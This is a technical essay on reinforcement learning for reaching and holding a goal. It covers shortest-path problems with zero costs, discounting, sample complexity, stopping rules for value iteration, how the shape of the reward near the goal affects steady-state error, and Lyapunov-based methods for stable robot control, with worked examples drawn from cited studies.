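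As δ shrinks to zero, the lowest cost in the modified problem approaches the lowest cost among proper policies, even if an improper policy has a lower cost in the original problem. At the place where waiting is free, the modified equation is J = min(J + δ, 1 + δ), whose only solution is 1 + δ. The limit is therefore 1, the cost of moving, while the lowest cost overall is 0. A nearly optimal policy for the modified problem is also proper, so the ties disappear.

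A smaller δ distorts the costs less but slows value iteration. The estimate at the waiting place starts at zero and rises by δ per sweep, so with δ = 0.01 it takes 101 sweeps to reach 1.01. The greedy policy waits while the estimate is still rising.

A constant cost per step does not work in the linear example, because the best stable policy halves x at every step but never reaches exactly 0, so its total cost would be infinite. Bertsekas instead uses a penalty that shrinks as the state approaches the goal, such as δx². With δ = 0.01, the iteration becomes P → 4P/(P + 1) + 0.01, which no longer stays at zero when started there. It passes 2.8 after seven sweeps and converges to 3.013. As δ approaches 0, this limit approaches 3.

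The form of the penalty determines which policies count as stable, because it sets how fast the state must approach the goal for the total penalty to stay finite. Different penalties can therefore lead to different limits, all of which solve the original Bellman equation. The smallest solution is the lowest cost over all policies. Under mild conditions, the largest solution is the lowest cost among policies that reach the goal exactly in finite time. In this example, reaching 0 costs 4x² in one step, 3.2x² in two and about 3.05x² in three. These costs approach 3x², so the largest solution is also 3x².

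### What discounting buys and costs

With finitely many states, a discount factor γ makes each sweep a contraction, meaning the sweep multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. Without a discount, this can fail even if both of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's conditions hold. Hansen describes their example of an agent that can loop at a cost of 1 or move to the goal at a cost of 2. Initial guesses of 0 and 0.5 become 1 and 1.5 after one sweep, so the gap is still 0.5, although both reach 2 on the next sweep. An initial guess of −100 takes 102 sweeps to reach 2.

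Discounting is mathematically equivalent to ending the episode at random. With a discount factor of γ, the agent behaves as though every action had a probability of 1 − γ of taking it straight to the goal. Every policy is then proper, even one that would otherwise never reach the goal, which is why the estimates converge so reliably.

Discounting can make it optimal never to reach the goal. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it waits and −12 for crossing difficult ground to the goal in a single action. Without discounting, the agent crosses. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever has a return of −10, so the agent waits. It crosses only if γ exceeds about 0.917. Value iteration converges to the correct answer in both cases, but at γ = 0.9 the designer has specified the wrong problem.

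Discounting does not remove the extra solution in the linear example either. At γ = 0.9 the equation has two solutions, P = 0 and P ≈ 2.89, and value iteration still stays at zero if it starts there. The contraction argument requires the largest difference between two value functions over all states to be finite, but here the difference grows with x².

### How much data a learner needs

So far the agent has known the probabilities and costs. A learner has to estimate the probabilities, and a zero cost can then make the problem impossible. In the simplest case, the learner has a simulator that it can set to any state and action to observe what happens next. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2021) gave the first bounds on how many samples are enough. *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni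 and colleagues, 2022) then proved how many are necessary.

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, B the best policy's expected cost from the worst starting state, and c_min the lowest cost of any action outside the goal. To find a policy within ε of the best with high probability, any algorithm needs on the order of

B³SA / (c_min ε²)

samples in the worst case. Halving the lowest cost doubles the requirement. The ratio B/c_min is the longest that the best policy could take on average to reach the goal. Even if it is much faster in fact, the learner must collect enough data to rule out a slow alternative that costs less.

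If the lowest cost is zero, no finite number of samples is enough for some problems. Chen and colleagues prove this with an agent that can wait for free or pay ½ to go to the goal. Suppose the learner has drawn n samples and waiting has always left the agent where it was. Two other worlds would probably look the same:

- Waiting has a 1 in n chance of leading to a state from which the goal costs 1.
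- Waiting has a 1 in n chance of leading to the goal for free.

In either world, when n is large, there is about a 37% chance that the rare event never occurs in n trials of waiting. A learner is wrong by ½ in the first world if it chooses to wait, and in the second if it chooses to pay. More samples don't help, because for any n there are worlds where the event is even rarer.

The problem becomes learnable again if the learner knows that the best policy takes at most T steps on average from any state. T can then replace B/c_min in the bound whenever it is smaller, so the bound is finite even when c_min is zero. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues achieves this bound, up to logarithmic factors. It solves a version of the task with a fixed time limit and a large penalty for not being at the goal when time runs out, then repeats the resulting policy until the agent reaches the goal. If the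 policy's expected cost for one attempt, including the penalty, is no more than the penalty, then the expected cost of repeating it in the original task is no more than that of the single attempt.

Without such knowledge, the learner can aim to match only the policies that reach the goal reasonably fast. Tarbouriech and colleagues compare against policies whose average time to the goal is at most θ times the shortest possible. They raise every cost below ε/(2θD) to that level, where ε is the permitted error and D is an estimate of the shortest average time from the worst state. If ε = 0.1, θ = 2 and D = 10, the minimum cost becomes 0.0025. Such a policy takes at most 20 steps on average, so the change adds at most 0.05 to its average cost, which is half the permitted error. Their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε³. Chen and colleagues improved this to 1/ε² with their own limit on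 the average time.

A limit on the average time to reach the goal can make random choices optimal, as a cost budget can. Suppose one action always reaches the goal at a cost of 1, while another is free but reaches it with probability ⅓. If the average time may not exceed two steps, the best policy takes the free action with probability ¾ at each step, for an expected cost of ½.

A real robot can't be set to an arbitrary state, so it has to learn from whole episodes. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs can then grow exponentially, roughly as A raised to the smaller of B and S. An efficient method exists if the lowest cost is positive and the agent can always go straight to the goal at a fixed cost, as when a person carries a stuck robot there.

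Results are more encouraging for regret, which is the total cost the learner incurs over K episodes minus the best policy's expected total cost. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues keeps a probability distribution over how the environment might behave, draws several candidates for each action and plans with the most favourable. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that grows with K only through them, its regret is at most about B√(SAK), the best possible rate. Once K is large, quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly halves the bound on average excess cost per episode. An earlier algorithm of this type had a bound larger by a factor of √S, which is ten for 100 states. Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to zero costs by again adding a small cost.

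However, low regret does not guarantee a policy that can be deployed. Tarbouriech and colleagues explain that a learner may change policies within an episode, so it can reach the goal every time even if none of those policies is proper. A robot that must run one fixed policy after training needs a stronger guarantee than low regret, and free waiting can make that guarantee impossible.

### Stopping early without losing stability

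Even with a known model, value iteration has to stop after finitely many sweeps. Hansen bounds the remaining error when every step outside the goal has a positive cost. The iteration must start from the exact costs of some proper policy. Choosing actions uniformly at random always works if any proper policy exists, because the agent will sometimes copy that policy by chance for long enough to arrive. Every later greedy policy is then proper too, and its cost exceeds the optimum by at most

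(largest change in one sweep) × (bound on the expected number of steps to the goal).

The current cost estimates give the bound on the number of steps. If each step costs at least 0.04, a total cost of 0.4 allows at most ten steps. Hansen tested this on a small grid with exits worth +1 and −1 and a cost of 0.04 per move. The error bound fell from 62.4 after one sweep to 0.44 after twelve. By then the lowest value among the ordinary cells was 0.358, compared with an exact value of 0.388, so the policy was much better than the bound guaranteed.

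For systems with continuous states, a stopping rule must also ensure that the final policy moves the state towards the goal. *When to stop value iteration* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2020) shows why a small change between sweeps is evidence that it does. If the iteration starts from zero, the estimate after k sweeps is the lowest cost of a k-step plan. The last sweep changes the estimate by at least the cost of that plan's final step. If states away from the goal have a high cost, a small change means that the plan ends close to the goal.

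The linear system shows why a fixed threshold brings the state only near the goal. Let the next state again be 2x + u, but let each step cost x² + u². Starting from zero, value iteration gives estimates Px² with P = 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on towards 4.236. Suppose the controller reruns value iteration at every state it reaches and stops when the estimate there changes by at most 0.1. At x = 0.25 the first sweep changes the estimate by only 0.0625, so the controller stops with the policy u = 0, and x doubles to 0.5. There it runs four sweeps and finds a policy that brings x to 0.2, where it again stops after one sweep and x doubles.

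A threshold proportional to x² solves this. With 0.23x², the controller runs four sweeps at every state, and each push reduces x to 0.4 of its previous value. Granzotto and colleagues prove exponential convergence for any threshold εσ(x) with ε < a²/b. Here σ(x) measures the distance from the goal, each step costs at least aσ(x), and the lowest total cost is at most bσ(x). In the example, σ(x) is x², a is 1 and b is 4.236, so the proof covers any ε below 0.236. For a harder nonlinear system, they obtain a limit of 1/14. Stopping by such a rule on that system took 91% fewer sweeps than fixing the number in advance for comparable guarantees.

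In 2026 Granzotto and colleagues extended the theory to discounted costs and to nonzero initial guesses, which can speed up convergence. They also proved that the iteration always ends after finitely many sweeps under a broad class of stopping rules. Their bounds on the remaining error stay finite at γ = 1, where the standard discounted bounds become infinite.

These guarantees require the costs to indicate when the state is far from the goal. If each step costs only u², a value iteration that starts from zero changes nothing in its first sweep. It therefore stops immediately under every stopping rule, and the controller keeps u at zero while x doubles at each step.

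## How steep the reward should be near the goal

The stopping rules of Granzotto and colleagues require costs that rise with distance from the goal. Robot designers often do this by making each step's reward a function of the distance x to the target. The slope of that function is the change in reward per unit of distance. Where the slope is shallow, moving closer to the target barely increases the reward.

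### Five reward profiles

| Profile | Reward | Slope at x = 1 | Slope at x = 0.01 | Reward lost at x = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −x² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Absolute value | −x | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Narrow exponential | e^(−20x²) | 0.0000001 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Wide plus narrow exponential | 0.6e^(−0.5x²) + 0.4e^(−20x²) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| Step | 1 if x ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

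A quadratic reward is steep far from the goal, but its slope shrinks to zero at the goal. With the absolute value, each millimetre closer to the goal raises the reward by the same amount. The narrow exponential is steepest at about x = 0.16 and practically constant around x = 1, so an agent that starts there can't learn from the reward which way to go. Adding a wide exponential restores a slope at that distance. A step reward, like the arrival reward, gives no direction, and an agent inside the region has no reason to move closer to the centre.

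Exponentials of x² also flatten out at the goal, but an exponential of x keeps its slope there. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to follow human motions, adds an exponential of x, 5e^(−x/10), to the quadratic penalty −x², where x is a scaled error. The steepness of the sum is 0.52 at x = 0.01 and 2.45 at x = 1.

### Why a small error remains

Suppose the agent rests at x = 0.01 and could reach the goal in one action. Waiting one step first adds one penalty, which is 0.0001 with the quadratic reward and 0.01 with the absolute-value reward. If the learned value estimates are off by 0.001, the error is larger than the quadratic penalty, and the agent may stay where it is. The absolute-value penalty is ten times larger than the error, so moving still has the higher estimated value.

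The steady-state error is the distance from the goal that remains once the system has settled. With value estimates of this accuracy, it can be as large as 0.03 under the quadratic reward but only 0.001 under the absolute value. Multiplying the quadratic reward by 100 would raise the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.01 at x = 0.01, but also from 1 to 100 at x = 1. A neural network's errors usually grow with the range of values it has to fit.

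A competing reward makes the problem worse. *Precision at Speed* (2026) rewards an excavator controller for progress along a path and subtracts a penalty of c², where c measures its deviation. If progress could earn up to 0.01 per step regardless of c, a step could have a positive net reward until c reached 0.1. Quadrupling the progress reward would double that limit to 0.2. The paper instead multiplies the progress reward by a narrow exponential of c, so that progress made far from the path earns little. Quadrupling the progress reward then raises the limit only from 0.055 to 0.072.

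### Quadratic and absolute rewards in practice

In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška (2014) trained a one-joint robot arm to raise a weight from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. The penalty was 5 times the squared angle error plus 0.1 times the squared velocity. Over 50 experiments, the average steady-state error with this penalty was 0.142 radians (about 8°). Replacing the squares with absolute values, which are steeper near the goal, reduced the error to 0.045 radians. Square roots are steeper still, but the error with them was 0.249 radians. Some of the square-root runs settled on the target, while others oscillated or kept an offset.

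Engel and Babuška attribute the quadratic result to the large penalty on fast movement. One step at 10 radians per second incurs the same penalty as about 100 steps (a whole trial) at an error of 0.142. With absolute values, it incurs the same penalty as 1.4 such steps. Discounting further reduces the penalty for the remaining error, so a policy that slows down early and stops at the wrong angle can score higher than a faster one that stops at the correct angle.

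However, the arm could slow down early and cover the last 0.142 radians over one second. The velocity penalty would then be about 0.002 per step, compared with 0.1 for leaving the error in place. The best policy under the quadratic reward should therefore leave a smaller error than the learned policy did, which suggests that learning was imprecise near the goal.

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, provide evidence for this. In one simulated task, a car had to keep a set gap behind another car. In the other, a car had to move 4 m sideways into the next lane. These were the steady-state errors:

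| Reward | Gap error (m) | Lane error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.27 | 0.023 |
| Quadratic plus integral, from a set time | 0.0073 | 0.00018 |
| Quadratic plus integral, phased in | 0.0092 | 0.00049 |
| Absolute value | 0.0029 | 0.000055 |

Wang and colleagues also computed the optimal trajectory for the quadratic reward. Its final gap error was less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and its total cost was 9.12. The learned policy had an error of 27 cm, but its total cost was 9.24, only 1.3% higher, because an error of that size reduces their scaled reward by only about 0.0001 per step.

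The integral term adds up the absolute error over time and penalises the square of the sum, so a small offset incurs a large penalty if it lasts. In the gap task, the sum starts at step 125 of 600. By the last step, an offset of 0.27 m would incur a penalty of about 0.46, over 4,000 times its quadratic penalty. Starting the sum at the first step made training very slow, and sometimes training did not converge. One weakness is that the agent's inputs did not include the sum, so identical inputs could lead to different penalties.

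The absolute reward gave the smallest errors but abrupt control, with spikes in jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and in how fast the car's wheels turned. The reward's constant slope may contribute, because it rewards the agent as much for closing the last centimetre as the first. But Wang and colleagues also changed the control penalties from squares to absolute values. With squares, one jerk of size 10 is penalised ten times as much as ten jerks of size 1, whereas with absolute values the total penalty is the same, so the spikes may come from this change instead. A reward with absolute position error and squared control penalties would separate the two effects, but they did not test one.

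### Combining wide and narrow rewards

A narrow reward works best when the agent starts near the goal. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained controllers for simulated plasma in a fusion device. When the task was only to hold the plasma's initial shape, narrowing the reward to about half its width cut the average shape error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm.

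In a harder task, the controller had to bring two special points of the magnetic field together. Using the narrow reward from the start raised the average error in their location from 0.67 cm to 1.20 cm. Training with the wide reward first and then the narrow one cut the error to 0.29 cm, while extra training with the wide reward alone cut it only to 0.54 cm. Each figure is an average over five runs.

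Narrowing the reward gradually brought no significant gain in the easier task. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the value function could not adapt fast enough to the changing reward. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) still uses gradual narrowing, tightening its exponentials linearly while training humanoid robots to follow motions. *NFQ2.0* (2025) narrowed the target zone for a pole on a cart in two jumps, from 0.3 to 0.05 and then to 0.0005, and obtained its most stable policy. It also raised the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.999 at the first jump, so the narrower zone may not explain the whole gain.

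*PolicyIK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines gradual rewards with one that jumps at the goal tolerance. The robot arm must bring its gripper within 1 mm and 0.2° of a target pose and hold it there. The narrower of the two main distance rewards has a width of 5 cm, so it changes by only 2% over the last millimetre. *PolicyIK* therefore adds 1 for every time step within tolerance and a further reward each time the error reaches a new low.

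In simulation, the arm met the tolerance on 93.5% of tasks. Of the tasks where it entered the tolerance, it failed to hold the pose throughout the final second on 2.4% with the reward for staying and 7.8% without it.

### Tuning the reward and the termination limits together

Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, trained a simulated four-rotor drone to fly to a point and hover. They wanted a baseline policy, a faster "acrobatic" one and a slower one for inspection work. Along with the horizontal position reward, they changed the speed at which an episode ends:

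| Policy | Horizontal position reward, before weighting | Speed limit, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobatic | 0.6e^(−4x²) + 0.4e^(−20x²) | 1.25 |
| Baseline | 0.6e^(−0.5x²) + 0.4e^(−20x²) | 1 |
| Inspection | 0.6e^(−4x²) + 0.4e^(−150x²) | 0.25 |

Other terms reward survival, correct height, low speed and level flight, and penalise sudden changes in action. The inspection policy also has tighter limits on tilt and rotation. Breaking a limit ends the episode, so the agent learns to stay within it.

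Each policy trained for 6 million steps, with five random seeds. In 100 test flights from random positions, the acrobatic policy settled fastest and the inspection policy slowest, as intended. At least three-quarters of the flights had no overshoot in position. Steady-state errors stayed within 2%, or 2 cm for the target height of 1 m. A drawback of the strict limits was that the inspection policy needed about 700,000 steps to learn to survive under them.

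At 1 cm from the target, the inspection reward is about seven times as steep as the baseline. At 2 m, the acrobatic and inspection position rewards are practically flat, yet both policies reached the target from such distances. A reward that is flat far from the target, like an arrival reward, need not prevent learning if the agent sometimes gets close. The tests were all simulated flights, and they can't show which change altered the settling time because each policy's training changed several rewards and limits at once.

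### Removing the error outside the reward

A steeper reward can't help if the controller has no good way to maintain the correction. Gravity makes a robot arm settle slightly away from its commanded joint angles, so the command must include a lasting offset. Liu and colleagues add each action to the previous command, which preserves the offset when the action is zero. When they instead added each action to the arm's current position and kept the same reward, success at the strict tolerance fell from 84.3% to 30.8%.

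Engineers often remove such offsets with integral control, which pushes harder the longer an error lasts. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds an integrator to the agent's actions. Tracey and colleagues gave the agent its average past error as an extra input. This considerably reduced the offset in the plasma current over three runs, though shape errors rose slightly.

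*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) moves the target instead. If a robot sent to position 1 stops at 0.95, an "adviser" based on integral control sets a false target beyond 1. If each correction shifts the target by the remaining error and the robot follows 80% of the shift, the error falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002. The method requires a policy that is already stable and responds to changes in its target.

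The adviser reduced steady-state errors in three simulated tasks, and a real quadcopter reached a requested roll angle of 5° only with the adviser. The rewards for the simulated arm and quadcopter used plain distance, which has a constant slope, and the errors still occurred. But the arm's training episodes ended once it came within 0.1 of the target, so the agent had little reason to get closer, which may account for part of the error.

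### A reward built for a deadline and an accuracy

In *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023) shape the reward to meet specified performance requirements. The designer chooses a goal region as large as the permitted steady-state error, a deadline for entering it (the settling time) and a minimum time before leaving. The method adds a bonus for every step that ends in the region and a penalty for leaving it. These additions may change the optimal policy, unlike shaping that preserves it. With suitable bonus and penalty values, any trajectory whose discounted return exceeds a chosen threshold meets all the requirements.

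Suppose the original reward is zero, γ is 0.9, the deadline is step 5 and the agent must not leave before step 11. With a threshold of 10 and a bonus of 1.6 for each step in the region, an agent that arrives at step k and stays gets a return of 16 × 0.9^(k−1). This is 10.5 for step 5 and 9.4 for step 6, so only an agent that arrives by the deadline passes the threshold. The bonus must be above 1 so that an agent that is always in the region can pass, and at most 1.69 so that one that arrives late cannot. The penalty for leaving must be at least 13.9.

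The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The system is deterministic.
- The original reward has known bounds, and the bonus makes the worst step inside the region at least as good as the best step outside.
- The threshold is at least the highest return possible without ever entering the region.
- Some policy has a return above the threshold from the given starting state.

The optimal policy then meets the requirements. The method does not show whether any policy can pass, which depends on the system. The designer can also check a learned policy by comparing its estimated value with the threshold, provided the estimate and the true return are on the same side of it. Some good policies fail this check. With a bonus of 1.1 in the example, only a policy that arrives at step 1 passes.

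De Lellis and colleagues tested the method on swinging up a pendulum, which had to reach the goal within 500 steps and stay there until step 1,000. All five learned policies succeeded. On Lunar Lander, where a neural network stored the values, all five also succeeded.

The pendulum's original reward ranged from about −16 to 0, but the bonus was 15,200 per step and the penalty for leaving the goal region was 35 billion. The penalty is so large because discounting at γ = 0.99 multiplies a loss at step 1,000 by about 0.00004. Such values make the reward change abruptly at the edge of the goal region, which De Lellis and colleagues warn can hamper neural networks. They recommend the smallest values that satisfy the conditions. For the pendulum, their formulas would have allowed a threshold of 0 instead of 10,000, with a bonus of 2.6 and a penalty of about 6 million.

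### Signs that a profile is too flat or too steep

If the reward is too flat near the goal, the agent tends to stop at a similar offset from the goal in every trial, and its total reward stops improving. The designer can compare the penalty for one step at that offset with the typical error of the value estimates. If the penalty is smaller than the error, a steeper reward should help. If it is much larger, the cause of the offset is more likely to be gravity, a missing input or an episode that ends too early.

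If the reward is too flat far from the goal, the agent receives almost no reward for long periods, and success depends on the random seed. Starting some episodes next to the goal helps diagnose this problem. If the agent can hold the goal from there but never reaches it from a distance, it needs either a reward that starts rising farther from the goal or a starting distance that increases gradually during training. Liu and colleagues used the second method to train a real robot arm.

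A reward that is too steep near the goal can make the agent cross the target repeatedly or send jerky commands to the motors. If the reward is exponential, results may also change sharply with its width, as they did for a baseline motion-tracking controller in *APEX* (2025).

The return can fall during training even when the reward profile is good. The pendulum's return fell as its policy improved, because the agent spent more time in the goal region and random exploratory actions pushed it out more often. Test runs without exploration show whether the policy itself leaves the region.

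## Lyapunov functions that lead the agent to the goal

Even with a well-chosen reward profile, the agent has to discover which sequence of actions leads to the goal. A control Lyapunov function reduces this long-range problem to a test of a single step. It is a function L of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, where some action can always lower it. An action passes the test if it lowers L.

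For cells 2 to 6 of the corridor, the distance to cell 6 is a Lyapunov function that leads the agent to the goal. It is 4 at cell 2, and each step to the right lowers it by 1. No such function can cover cells 0 and 1, because the agent can't get from there to the goal.

An agent can lower L at every step and still never reach the goal. For example, if it lowers L from 1 by ¼, then ⅛, then 1/16 and so on, L never falls below ½. This can't happen if L and the controlled system are continuous and the state stays in a bounded region. If those conditions don't hold, the designer can require a minimum drop in L at every step.

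### Allowing only actions that lower L

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) restricts the agent to actions that either enter the goal or lower the Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount Δ. From any state s, the agent then reaches the goal within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up.

To prove this, call the rounded number k and suppose the agent takes k allowed actions without reaching the goal. Each action lowers L by at least Δ, so L is now at most L(s) − kΔ, which is zero or less. But L is positive everywhere outside the goal, so the agent must have reached it.

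The proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so the agent can explore at random or follow a partly trained network and still reach the goal on time. L never rises above its starting value along the way. If L is higher than that at every failure state, the agent is safe both during and after training.

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee a drop in L. Perkins and Barto's stochastic version requires three things:

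- L never exceeds some number U outside the goal.
- At each step, the agent chooses a suitable action with probability at least q.
- A suitable action enters the goal or lowers L by Δ with probability at least p.

Let n be U/Δ, rounded up. The agent always reaches the goal after n successes in a row, and any n steps are all successes with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. The probability that the agent has not reached the goal after mn steps is therefore at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)^m, which goes to zero as m grows. With U = 4, Δ = 1, p = 0.8 and q = 1, this bound is about 0.5% after 40 steps. However, L can rise between successes, so this version does not by itself keep the agent away from failure.

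### Swinging up a pendulum

Perkins and Barto tested the restriction on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum had to gain energy by swinging back and forth. Its energy is 1 + cos θ + ½v², where θ is the angle from upright and v is the angular velocity. This equals 2 when the pendulum is upright and at rest, so they set L to 2 minus the energy.

A push in the direction of motion adds energy and lowers L. Once the energy reaches 2, the pendulum swings to the upright position without another push. Perkins and Barto compared four sets of actions, with 25 runs of 20,000 training trials for each. After every training trial, they ran a test trial without exploration, which ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

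| Available actions | Success in first 10 test trials | Average time in last 1,000 test trials | Longest test trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising pushes only | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising pushes and constant torques | 96% | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Constant torques, switched off at energy 2 | 82% | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller | 50% | 18.7 s | Timed out |

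Only the fully restricted agent reached the goal in every trial. Adding energy-raising pushes to the other actions did not guarantee this, because the agent could still choose a constant torque repeatedly and drive the pendulum into a cycle that never reached the goal.

The restriction made the final policy about 12% slower than the fastest one. A pendulum gains little energy near its turning points, where it barely moves. Pushing against the motion there turns the pendulum around sooner and leaves more time at high speed, but the restricted agent could not do this because it briefly lowers the energy. The agent in the last row could also keep pushing after the energy reached 2 and brake near the top.

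A simulated three-joint robot arm showed the same trade-off. The restricted agent's final average cost was 13% higher, but its worst test trial cost 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unrestricted agent. But on a pendulum with random disturbances, actions designed to return it to upright did not worsen the final result. With these actions, the pendulum spent 193 seconds of each 999-second trial away from upright, compared with 203 seconds with simple torques.

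### The discount factor and stability

A policy's own value function can sometimes serve as a Lyapunov function, but discounting may prevent this. Let ℓ be the cost of the current step, V(x) the policy's total discounted cost from state x, and x′ the next state. Since V(x) = ℓ + γV(x′), the change in V over one step is

V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ] / γ.

V therefore falls whenever the current step's cost ℓ is greater than (1 − γ) times the total cost V(x). Without discounting (γ = 1), any positive step cost is enough.

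Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use this identity to derive a condition that also covers imperfect policies. Let Q(x) be the part of the step cost that depends only on the state. Suppose the lowest possible total cost is at most C × Q(x), and the learned policy's cost exceeds the lowest by at most δ × Q(x). Since ℓ is at least Q(x), the policy is stable if

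C + δ < 1/(1 − γ).

A system that is harder to stabilise has a larger C, so it needs a higher discount factor or a more accurate policy. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) uses the same identity to give conditions under which policy iteration produces stable policies after enough rounds.

Take the linear system from the discussion of stopping rules, with next state 2x + u and step cost x² + u². Its lowest total cost is Px², where P solves

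γP² + (1 − 5γ)P = 1.

Here C = P, because Q(x) = x². For the optimal policy, δ is zero and the general condition becomes P < 1/(1 − γ), which holds when γ is above 0.75. But by direct calculation, the optimal push turns x into 2x/(1 + γP). This shrinks x whenever γP is above 1, which holds for every γ above 1/3.

The general condition is stricter because it leaves out the control cost u². If ℓ includes u², the test (1 − γ)V < ℓ gives exactly 1/3. With more state variables, however, V can rise for a while even though the state is converging. In the two-dimensional example of de Brusse and colleagues, a test that includes the control cost guarantees stability only for γ of at least 0.97, although the system is stable for every γ above 0.12. They derive a weaker condition that does not require V to fall, and it holds for γ of at least 0.30.

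### Adding the change in W to the cost

Westenbroek and colleagues reduce the discount factor that a task needs by changing its cost. They choose a candidate function W, which may be only roughly a control Lyapunov function, and make the cost of each step

ℓ + W(x′) − W(x).

The added term favors actions that lower W, but the agent may still raise W if doing so gives a better result later. Potential-based shaping would multiply W(x′) by γ and leave the best policy unchanged. The term here omits γ in order to change the best policy when γ is below 1.

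Let Z(x) be the policy's total discounted cost under the new formula, so that Z(x) = ℓ + W(x′) − W(x) + γZ(x′). The function W + γZ is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Rearranging the equation shows that in one step it changes by

(1 − γ)Z(x) − ℓ.

The stability condition therefore has the same form as before. If the lowest possible Z(x) is at most c × Q(x), and the learned policy's Z(x) exceeds that minimum by at most d × Q(x), the policy is stable when c + d < 1/(1 − γ).

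c can be negative, because lowering W counts as a negative cost, whereas C is at least 1. If some action always lowers W by at least ℓ, the agent can keep the new cost of every step at or below zero. Then c is at most zero and the best policy is stable at any discount factor, even γ = 0. A smaller c also allows a larger d, so a worse policy can still be stable.

In the linear system, let W be wx². At γ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and minimises u² + w(2x + u)², since the other terms do not depend on u. The best push turns x into 2x/(1 + w), so the system is stable when w > 1. The general condition is again stricter and requires w > 3.

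At w = 4.236, W equals the lowest undiscounted cost, and looking one step ahead gives the optimal undiscounted policy. The exact value of w is not critical. The undiscounted cost is 18% above the lowest possible for the w = 2 policy and only 5% above it for the w = 10 policy.

The same system shows how W makes room for worse policies. Suppose a policy multiplies x by a constant factor at each step. It is stable if the factor lies between −1 and 1, but the general condition can confirm this only for part of that range:

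| Cost | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | −0.53 to 0.93 |
| With W = 10x² | −0.58 to 0.94 | −0.77 to 0.97 |

Adding W at γ = 0 makes the condition cover about as many policies as raising γ to 0.9. A lower discount factor usually makes learning easier, because the agent does not have to estimate the effects of its actions far into the future.

### Learning on real robots in minutes

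Westenbroek and colleagues used the new cost to correct controllers that had worked in simulation or were poorly tuned. One task was to swing up a pole on a real cart. They first trained a policy with γ = 0.999 for about 15,000 simulated seconds, but it failed on the real machine. They then used the value function from simulation as W, set γ to 0 and trained a small correction to the policy. After one 10-second attempt on the real machine, the controller could swing the pole up and balance it. After a second attempt, it did so consistently and recovered from several pushes.

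For a four-legged robot, they designed W by hand from a much simplified linear model. With γ = 0 and five minutes of data from the real robot, the learned correction greatly improved how well the robot followed a requested speed. In another test, the robot carried a load equal to a third of its own mass, and one minute of data reduced its tracking error to about a third.

They compared the method with ordinary tracking costs only in simulation:

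| Task | Data needed with W | Data needed with the ordinary cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed tracking | 2,000 steps | 24,000 steps |
| Four-legged robot, added load | 22,000 steps | 48,000 steps |
| Two-legged robot, doubled mass | 40,000 steps | Not matched after 1.2 million steps |
| Pendulum, torque limit 20 | 5 rounds | 92 rounds |
| Pendulum, torque limit 4 | 198 rounds | 389 rounds |

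The pendulum results depended on how well W suited the torque limit. W was designed for unlimited torque and favoured swinging straight up. With a torque limit of 20, this was a good guess, and the agent needed about 5% of the data that the ordinary cost required. With a limit of 4, the motor could not always lower W, so the agent needed a higher discount factor and about half as much data as with the ordinary cost.

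### When no suitable function is known

Both methods need a useful Lyapunov function, and no general procedure finds one for every nonlinear system. Perkins and Barto acknowledge this, and also that their restriction may exclude the best policy, as it did for the pendulum. Their examples also assume known dynamics, so the agent could learn in simulation and would not need protection during training. They conjecture that a Lyapunov function that works for a class of systems could protect an agent that does not know which system in the class it is controlling.

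Westenbroek and colleagues' method addresses part of the objection, because W can be approximate and a higher γ lets the agent depart from it more freely. At γ = 1, the best policies are the same as under the original cost. The cart experiment shows that a value function learned in simulation can replace a hand-made W, but only if the real system is similar enough to the simulated one. In a simulated test, the method still worked after the researchers tripled the cart's mass and friction and increased the pole's mass and length by a quarter, but it failed when they halved the pole's mass and length.

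*An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) starts from a policy that already reaches the goal, however inefficiently. Engineers can often build one with standard control methods. The agent also learns a value estimate, which is negative away from the goal. At each step, the algorithm looks for an update to this estimate that makes the current state's value exceed the last accepted value by at least a fixed amount. If it finds one, the learned policy chooses the next action; otherwise, the original policy does.

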